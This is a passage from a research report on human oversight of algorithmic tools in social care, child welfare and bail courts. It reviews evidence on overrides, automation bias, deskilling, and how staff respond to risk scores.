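| Slow to dismiss | 54 | 7 | +26 |
| Quicker to dismiss | 81 | 16 | +17 |
| Very quick to dismiss | 108 | 32 | −20 |

Training that only urges staff to challenge the software makes them more willing to dismiss flags. That would help the reviewer who accepts every flag but harm the one who already dismisses 97. Better information about clients could help both, because it makes wrong flags easier to recognise.

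Benk and Miller showed experimentally that software can change how much evidence people need before making a judgement, their threshold, without changing their ability to judge correctly. They gave 290 lay people in the UK sets of sixteen words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. They needed less evidence to accept a theme than people who had no AI, and still less when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

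People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift in threshold, but they tested lay people on word puzzles, which is limited evidence about experts. Still, an accuracy figure alone would not reveal such a shift. A falls team could become more likely to judge flagged clients at risk without getting any better at telling who will fall.

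Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which reviewers can detect only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Even then, a single case seldom reveals a difference between groups. If the tool missed twice as many falls among men as among women, each missing flag would look like an ordinary mistake. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore give this task to people who watch results across many cases over days or weeks. The paper also points out that to intervene, someone must both understand that something is wrong and have the power to change it. A council can easily separate the two, for example when a social worker knows about Mrs Hall's bad nights but only a manager can unlock the field.

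### Consistency against discretion

Organisations often adopt software because they think human judgement is flawed or inconsistent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people whose imperfections a system was meant to overcome then oversee it. If a council bought funding software because its teams awarded different hours of care for the same needs, it has some reason not to let those teams change the results.

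The main argument for a locked field, which workers cannot override, is consistency, and the Australian government has used this argument to defend its home-care funding algorithm. Two people who give the same answers get the same hours, whoever assesses them. When workers can override the result, the hours also depend on how confident the worker is and how hard the family argues.

Dawes and colleagues recount how Dawes tested the equal-treatment argument on applicants to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. His department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. He secretly passed his colleagues the application of any such candidate who seemed to have a special strength that the scores did not reflect. None was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was an applicant above the cut-off with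 a comparable strength.

A social worker who wants more hours for Mrs Hall because her daughter works shifts should likewise ask how many other clients have a daughter on shifts and no extra hours. But an admissions committee ranks people for a limited number of places, whereas a care assessment has to establish what one person needs. If other clients also lack help at night, the council should correct their awards too, rather than refuse Mrs Hall the extra hours.

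Budget control is a harder problem. In a service with 1,000 clients on ten hours a week each, giving 15% of them four more hours would add 600 hours a week, or 6% of the total. Reductions elsewhere could offset this, but managers might then press staff to find them. A result that staff cannot override protects them from that pressure and from insistent families.

A lock still leaves social workers some discretion. A social worker who cannot change the ten hours can still record Mrs Hall's mobility as worse than it is to raise the total to fourteen. This is also an override, but it puts no reason on file and leaves a false record for the next assessor and for any model that developers later train on the data.

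The argument for allowing overrides starts with facts the software lacks, such as a client's broken leg. Rare conditions are a less clear case. If three clients in 1,000 have a particular disease, a trained model has little basis for predicting what they will need, but the social worker may never have met anyone with it either. She has good reason to distrust the score but no good basis for replacing it with her own guess, so it is better to ask a specialist or the family before choosing a figure.

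Even very accurate software would not remove duties to the individual. A care award is a decision about what someone should receive, so no later event will show whether ten or fourteen hours of care was correct. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, lists several purposes of a human in the loop besides accuracy, including giving reasons, respecting dignity and being accountable for the result. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on oversight usually focuses on the professional, when the central question is whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

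These duties, like the rule against fettering discretion, require someone to have the power to change an award, though not necessarily the social worker. Mrs Hall has little opportunity to question the result if the person explaining it cannot change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned, much as Green did, that adding a person to a decision should not become a way to deflect accountability.

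### One-way overrides and recorded reasons

Under a one-way rule, staff can add a visit or raise an award but cannot cancel or lower one. This lets them respond to needs that were missed and protects them from pressure to make cuts. In the falls example, it also prevents the more serious mistake, since a wrong dismissal is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. But staff could not cancel the visit to the flat of the man who is now in a nursing home, so the rule needs an exception for facts that someone can verify.

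Overrides that only add support increase spending, and they do little for consistency because the extra hours go to people whose workers are willing to argue for them. If the team has time for only 215 visits, each added visit also takes one from someone else. The 20% threshold is then not enough to decide who gets a visit, and the worker has to ask whether her client is at greater risk than the person who would lose theirs.

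Recording the reasons for overrides can make treatment more equal. If twenty of them mention help at night, a manager can have a question about it added to the assessment form, so that everyone is asked. Dawes and colleagues favour this use of staff knowledge, urging "that people use their heads to improve their models". They would also include a worker's overall impression as an input, to test whether it predicts anything. But this method is slow, and no form can cover every rare fact that should change a decision.

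Written reasons can also mislead. A busy worker may accept a wrong result to avoid writing a reason for overriding it, and a bad decision can come with a well-written reason. Outcomes are only a partial check. When a flagged client gets a visit and does not fall, the flag may have been a false alarm or the visit may have prevented a fall. Dawes and colleagues mention a similar argument, that clinicians' predictions of violence on a psychiatric ward might have looked wrong because precautions prevented the violence. They largely dismissed this as an excuse for poor predictions, but a falls service that acts on its flags cannot avoid the problem.

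A second opinion can limit excessive overrides without banning them. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. Across the ten datasets, this produced an average of 4.45 percentage points more correct decisions than giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which would be a lot of extra work for a council with a waiting list.

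The gain came from accepting good advice more often. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, well below the 80% for people who saw the advice and kept their own view. A blind second opinion would therefore lose many justified exceptions, including broken legs if nobody told the second person about them. In Mrs Hall's case, the second worker should hear that she is unsteady at night and that her daughter works shifts, check both facts, and then work out the hours without seeing either the ten-hour or the fourteen-hour figure.

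## Experiments on over-reliance and loss of skill

A second worker who checks a person's care hours should not see the first worker's figure, because people tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. To measure this tendency, researchers give people cases with known answers, along with advice that is deliberately wrong in some cases. They then compare people's accuracy after wrong advice with their accuracy after good advice or none. To measure loss of skill, they test how well people who have been using the software do the task without it.

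The experiments described here tested doctors, civil servants and members of the public. None tested social workers, care workers or nurses in care homes, and none used a care assessment as the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence up to August 2026, but included only studies of doctors and other staff who read screening images. His review therefore cannot show whether anyone has run similar experiments on care staff. He also selected the studies alone and does not claim to have found them all.

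These experiments are good evidence that trained people accept wrong advice. But because reading a scan is very different from judging how someone copes at home, they are a poor guide to how often a social worker would accept it.

### General deference and selective adherence

*Automation bias* (2012), by Kate Goddard and colleagues, is the standard older source and covers 74 studies from health care and other fields. In the clinical studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice from software made a wrong decision 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong unaided would get about 25 wrong with bad advice. The review linked over-reliance to heavy workloads, complex tasks and lack of time, which are all common in councils with waiting lists. The software studied was much older than today's language models, so the 26% figure is mainly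 of historical interest.

People may accept wrong advice from software because they trust software too much in general. They may also accept it selectively, when it fits a stereotype they already hold ("selective adherence"). Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both explanations in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), using hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs in the Netherlands.

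In the first of three experiments, 605 people saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, 904 people showed "selective adherence", following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither selective adherence nor a general tendency to defer to the algorithm. This experiment took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more cautious. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from one experiment with the public, and its result did not replicate among officials.

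Uneven correction of errors still matters for oversight, because an overall override rate would not reveal it. Suppose funding software gives 100 people too few hours, and half of them belong to a minority whose families the team believes "look after their own". If workers accept half of the wrong awards in each group, 50 errors remain. If they accept 40 of the 50 in the minority group and 10 of the 50 in the other group, 50 errors still remain, but the minority people given too few hours are four times as likely to be left short of care. The software made the same number of errors in both groups, and the workers created the inequality by correcting them unevenly.

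### Wrong suggestions and missing flags

Sánchez considers a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of over-reliance. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

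The first two columns of figures below give the results. The last two give each group's calculated overall accuracy if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the 40 test cases, or if only 5% were.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall, 30% of suggestions wrong | Right overall, 5% of suggestions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
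| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases that came with wrong suggestions. The gap between the first two columns overstates the harm, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have improved the readers' scores. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems hospitals use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

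With a 5% error rate, the overall accuracy of the most and least experienced groups differs by only about four percentage points. A council whose software is usually right could therefore see little sign of over-reliance in its overall accuracy, while the human check gave almost no protection to the few people with wrong results. The calculation assumes that those checking the results react to rare errors as they do to common ones. They may well be less alert when errors are rare, which would make the true figures worse.

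Staff can also rely too much on software when it raises no flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors. A falls team may face the same risk with clients the tool does not flag, and would not review those clients at all if its procedure covered only flagged ones.

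Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. This agrees with the Dutch finding that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than an expert's. Social workers might accept a wrong number of hours just as often if a manager proposed it instead of the council's software.

The ICO's draft guidance and the EU AI Act both require training for the people who check automated results, so it matters whether training prevents over-reliance. One trial tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group saw a language model's suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases, while a comparison group saw the suggestions without added errors. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model. Those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately,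 so the training did not fully prevent over-reliance. But the trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

The large study by Berger and colleagues suggests less over-reliance, since people usually kept their own answer when the AI's was wrong. Having their own answer to compare with the AI's may explain part of the difference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often when they see it before forming a view. A social worker who visits Mrs Hall before opening the software has at least had the chance to form a view.

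These findings do not show that people would do better without advice. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Evidence of benefit is stronger than evidence of harm, but as Sánchez points out, researchers usually design trials large enough to detect a benefit and seldom large enough to detect harm.

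### Advice written in prose

Sentences written by a summarising tool are harder to check than a suggested rating beside a picture. In the closest medical experiment, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After adjustment, the plausible range for the difference was from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

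These doctors had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but they gained little from it. They may have dismissed its correct answers or asked it poor questions, but the trial did not measure the reasons. Newer models are much more capable, so today's doctors might gain more, but they might also find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

Sánchez hypothesises that advice helps most when it is quick to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot on a scan, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. The hypothesis fits care records well, where an inferred phrase such as "low motivation" takes longer to check than a plain fact.

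Fluent writing can mislead readers. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's polished style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experts can do better when they set out to judge a text. Clinicians who assessed GPT-4's teaching descriptions of 184 diseases rated 56.0% as sufficient, 28.3% as partly deficient and 15.8% as inadequate. But they were looking for faults, whereas a social worker with a draft summary is usually trying to finish the record.

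None of these studies asked people to check a summary against the conversation it came from. An experiment could record mock home visits, insert errors into the summaries and note which ones social workers corrected. The errors should include omissions as well as false statements, since the screening readers' results suggest that people are less likely to notice something when the software doesn't flag it.

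### Detection rates in colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The task has little in common with social care, but the evidence is relevant because researchers could measure how well experienced professionals performed without AI, before and after they began to use it. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). AI software marks possible growths on the screen, and in one trial with 685 patients it raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

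*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then had it switched on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

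The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648) (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

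The study is observational, and the researchers describe several reasons its results could be misleading. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients were also slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 and over.

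In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) argues that differences between the patients probably still affected the result. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. This omission is serious because the number of examinations had nearly doubled, and hurried doctors would have found fewer adenomas even with their skills intact.

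Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A worker who has only stopped concentrating may recover quickly once she knows that nobody else is checking, without the retraining she would need if she had forgotten how to do the task.

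In a published letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably, as skill reallocation. When software reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. They think this becomes unsafe only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

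Taishi Okumura and colleagues did not find the same decline in a later study, which followed 53 doctors for three years and compared 4,712 colonoscopies with and without AI. In unaided examinations, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered one centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

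*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is a rougher measure than the adenoma detection rate. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal.

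The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and some of those who did the most were already good at finding polyps. The less experienced group's adjusted odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI, compared with before, was 1.03, where 1 means no change. For the experienced doctors it was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in the Polish study. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though it does not rule out a smaller one, and the two studies counted different growths.

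The studies also tested doctors at different stages of AI use. Those in Poland were switching between days with and without AI, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone. If that also applies to social care, a council's staff might do their worst unaided work during a short outage, because after a permanent withdrawal they would have time to regain the habit of working without the software. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to practise the fallback before an outage.

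### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced social worker who starts using a summarising tool has already written hundreds of assessments, but a newly qualified colleague may use the tool from her first week. If neither can write a good assessment when the system fails, the experienced worker has lost a skill that the new one never learned. Refresher practice may be enough for the experienced worker, but the new one would need to be taught from the beginning.

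Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI while learning a task may never develop the skills they need to oversee it. They connect this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and report no new measurements.

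The colonoscopy studies cannot settle the question either, because no one in them learned the task with AI from the start. All the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced. The less experienced doctors in Norway had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and they did more without AI before they started using it. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that trainees might wait for the software's markings and never learn to search the bowel systematically. They recommended regular training sessions without AI. Budzyń and colleagues replied that evidence about less experienced doctors was still scarce.

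Newly qualified social workers have no record of unaided work to compare with, so a before-and-after study could not measure the tool's effect on their skills. Researchers would need to randomly assign them to write their first year of assessments with or without the tool, and then ask both groups to complete the same assessments unaided. The test would have to cover analysis as well as writing, since a worker might write fluently but fail to notice that a client's account of her bad nights contradicts her daughter's.

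Zhou mentions a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity related to engagement than people who wrote without AI. This is unsurprising, since they did less of the work, and it does not show that they would write worse later. Concern about newly qualified workers is reasonable, and many staff shared it in interviews, but we cannot tell from these studies how often the harm occurs.

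### What invented cases leave out

Most of the experiments on wrong advice used written cases or sets of images. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in the criminal courts, sets out a model that helps show what such tests leave out. The software's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts. A person's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for useful facts that the software does not have and ε for distractions, such as tiredness or a misleading impression of someone's manner.

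A written case usually gives the participant and the software the same facts, so that the researcher can compare them fairly. This removes most of U, including what a social worker learns from watching Mrs Hall get out of her chair, and so removes the worker's best reason to reject a wrong result. An experiment may therefore exaggerate over-reliance among workers who know their clients well. The experiment also removes much of ε, because a participant who reads six cases in a quiet room will not miss something through answering the phone or hurrying to another visit.

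Participants in an experiment have little to do but read the case and answer, whereas a social worker facing a deadline might approve a summary without opening the transcript. If the summary contained an error, her manager could not tell from the file whether she had checked it and missed the error or had not checked at all. The difference matters because better training might help a worker who checked and missed the error but will do little for one who had no time to check.

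Participants also have no reason to fear the consequences of overriding the software. Council staff who raise a recommended ten hours of care to fourteen may have to write a justification, persuade a panel and explain the cost. If they accept the ten hours, the family may complain. These pressures push in opposite directions, and either could outweigh any effect the experiments measured.

Experimenters also need a right answer to score against. This is hard to establish for an award of care hours, because they would have to ask a panel of experts, who might disagree. An experiment could still show whether workers notice a plain factual error, such as a missing night-time need, but it could not measure over-reliance on the award itself as reliably.

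Results from real courts also show that experimental findings may not generalise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges frequently override them. There is little evidence on when those overrides make decisions better or worse.

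## Field studies of staff working with risk scores

Field studies include the knowledge and pressure that invented cases leave out, but real cases do not come with known right answers. If a family got no visit, nobody can be certain whether it needed one. Researchers judge such decisions indirectly, from hospital records, later arrests or, in one study, a fault in the software. The most informative studies come from child welfare and the bail courts. Research on adult care has mostly tested how well tools predict, and has much less often examined what staff do with the predictions.

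### Falls and admission alerts in home care

*Predicting risk of hospitalization among adult home care clients* (2025) presents a risk scale based on 1.8 million follow-up assessments from six countries. Home-care teams in three Danish municipalities have used alerts that follow a simple rule. A rise in the amount of home care a person uses triggers an alert, and a community nurse then checks the person's health.

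Testing a tool on past records measures its accuracy, but not what a nurse does when an alert arrives. A service also needs to know what share of alerts staff acted on, how many were false, and whether people with alerts came to less harm than similar people without them. There is little published evidence on these questions from adult care, and some of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the tools. The evidence on how staff respond to alerts from home sensors seems no better.

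*Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults* (Palacholla, Kvedar and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 370 people who received home care and had a personal alarm. The researchers concluded that combining predictions with extra help from nurses improved outcomes. But they tested the two together, so the nurses might have achieved the same result by choosing whom to help without the predictions. To isolate the effect of the scores, a trial would have to give both groups the same nursing support and show the scores to only one group's nurses.

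Cera, a large British home-care company, has evaluated its own falls tool. In *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures*, Heger, Windle and colleagues, who all work for Cera, describe daily alerts to branch staff, followed by fall-specific care tasks and a review of the care plan. The study tests these measures together. Cera collected the data on falls and has a stake in the result, since it says in *Developing and Applying Predictive Models to Identify Patients at Increased Risk* (2024) that it wants other care providers to adopt similar technology.

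Faculty, an AI company that worked with Cera on predicting hospital admissions, claims in *The power of data to keep people well at home* that the model predicted 80% of admissions one to seven days ahead, and that low-cost help could prevent up to half of these. These are marketing figures, and the 80% doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of a service's 1,000 clients go into hospital in a given week and the tool flags 8 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 990, staff get about 50 false alarms, and about one alert in seven is right. If it flags 20% of them, about one alert in 26 is right. In both cases, staff could prevent at most four admissions by Faculty's estimate.

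### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare agencies have been more open about what their staff do with scores. In August 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a predictive tool for the call screeners who answer its child protection hotline and decide whether to send an investigator to a family. The tool uses public records to estimate how likely it is that the county will later remove a child from home, or that someone will report the child again. It shows the highest result for any child in the family as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in", but screeners can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agrees.

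For a time, a fault made the live system read some entries in families' histories as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. This made it possible to compare families with similar displayed scores, some of which were correct and others too low or too high. Screeners who blindly followed the displayed scores would have investigated all these families at the same rate.

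Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of families marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have had the mark. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and outside the top band they hardly corrected the high ones.

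The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. The investigators visited the families, so their decisions are better evidence. In the same 11 to 15 band, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The screeners had apparently recognised families who needed help.

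The screeners may not have recognised that a score was faulty, since a screener who ignored the score and relied on the call would also have "corrected" the errors. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the families who qualified for the mandatory mark, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They may have relied on the score when a call was vague and on the call when it was clear.

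De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result but could not test them separately. Screeners heard the allegation and could open the county's own records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether newer staff would do as well. The data end in December 2017, and it is uncertain whether the county still uses the tool.

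*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resist risk scores, cites research in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which call screeners' decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have. Green acknowledged this result in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, but also cited evidence from elsewhere that wrong outputs make experts' judgements worse.

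### A randomised trial in Colorado

Researchers could use the wrong scores in Allegheny to study whether staff could resist an error, but not whether the tool made children safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested the effect on safety in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The county's tool, like Allegheny's, gave a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare services and did not use the new allegation.

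The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. A computer randomly selected which households' scores teams could see. Using the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so the result falls short of the usual 5% standard. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes in advance but chose the index later, which weakens this result a little. The number of children with extremely high harm fell by 60%. This result was statistically stronger, but they had not planned to test it. They found no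 clear change in repeat reports or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and children with high scores were no more likely to be among them. One good reason was that state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history. Another was that the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might add little. The teams had to decide whether an investigation would help, and the score estimated only how much danger a child was in.

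The teams chose different children to investigate when they had the tool, and found injuries in about 11% of those they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards. This was clearest among children with the top score of 20. Those who were not investigated later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above with it (p = 0.070 for the difference). When teams saw a top score and still decided against a visit, the child was usually fairly safe.

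Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams with the tool mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". The researchers infer that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have helped, whatever the score.

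The law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated one that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with the tool did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that staff with a score do better than the score alone is therefore weaker than the evidence that they do better than staff working only from memory and records.

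The simulated algorithm would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Real teams with the tool seemed to treat Black children and other children more equally. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than others, and this gap disappeared when teams could see the score. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

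### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from bail courts, where judges decide whether defendants go free or stay in jail before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. By law, judges there had to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

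A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 83% with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released minus the rate among those the algorithm would have released. A positive number means that her overrides made decisions less accurate.

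A defendant in jail cannot miss court, so the records do not show what detained people would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes under lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released more people.

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm. If 830 of 1,000 defendants are released, that means about 20 more people who miss court or are arrested. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

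The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases that were similar on the facts it used. The two groups differed in how they used other facts. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The weaker judges, but not the better ones, became less likely to release unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. NBER's graph shows a fall of about 12 percentage points within two work periods.

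Overrides can also be unfair in ways that an average does not show. *Ghosting the Machine* cites a Kentucky study in which judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from what each study compared. Grimon and Mills mainly compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a score with the algorithm alone. A score could therefore help judges even if they would do better still by following it every time. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial in the courts that made the same comparison as Grimon and Mills and found no significant difference in judges' error rates, so differences between the settings must explain some of the conflict.

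| | Allegheny hotline | Colorado teams | Bail judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool gave staff | A score, with investigation as the default for the highest removal scores | A score, with no recommendation | A score and a recommendation to release or detain |
| What staff also knew | The call and the correct family records | The new allegation | A report with details of the charge, address and officers' concerns |
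| Time for the decision | Time to open the records | A team discussion, 15 minutes or more in about a quarter of cases | Usually decided before a hearing of under five minutes |
| What researchers compared | Wrong scores with recalculated ones | Staff with and without the score | Judges' decisions with the algorithm's |

Extra information is the most convincing explanation. In Colorado the developers had left the new allegation out of the model, so the team always knew something important that the score did not reflect. Bail judges had extra facts too, but some were misleading, and the judges usually decided from a written report without speaking to the defendant. The better judges had the same kind of report as the weaker ones, so staff also need to know which facts predict the outcome.

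Time probably also matters, though none of these studies varied it. The benefit in Colorado's long discussions may have come from the difficulty of the cases rather than the extra time. Team discussion might have helped too, since colleagues can challenge a weak reason for departing from a score. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams made fairer decisions on some measures, but the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

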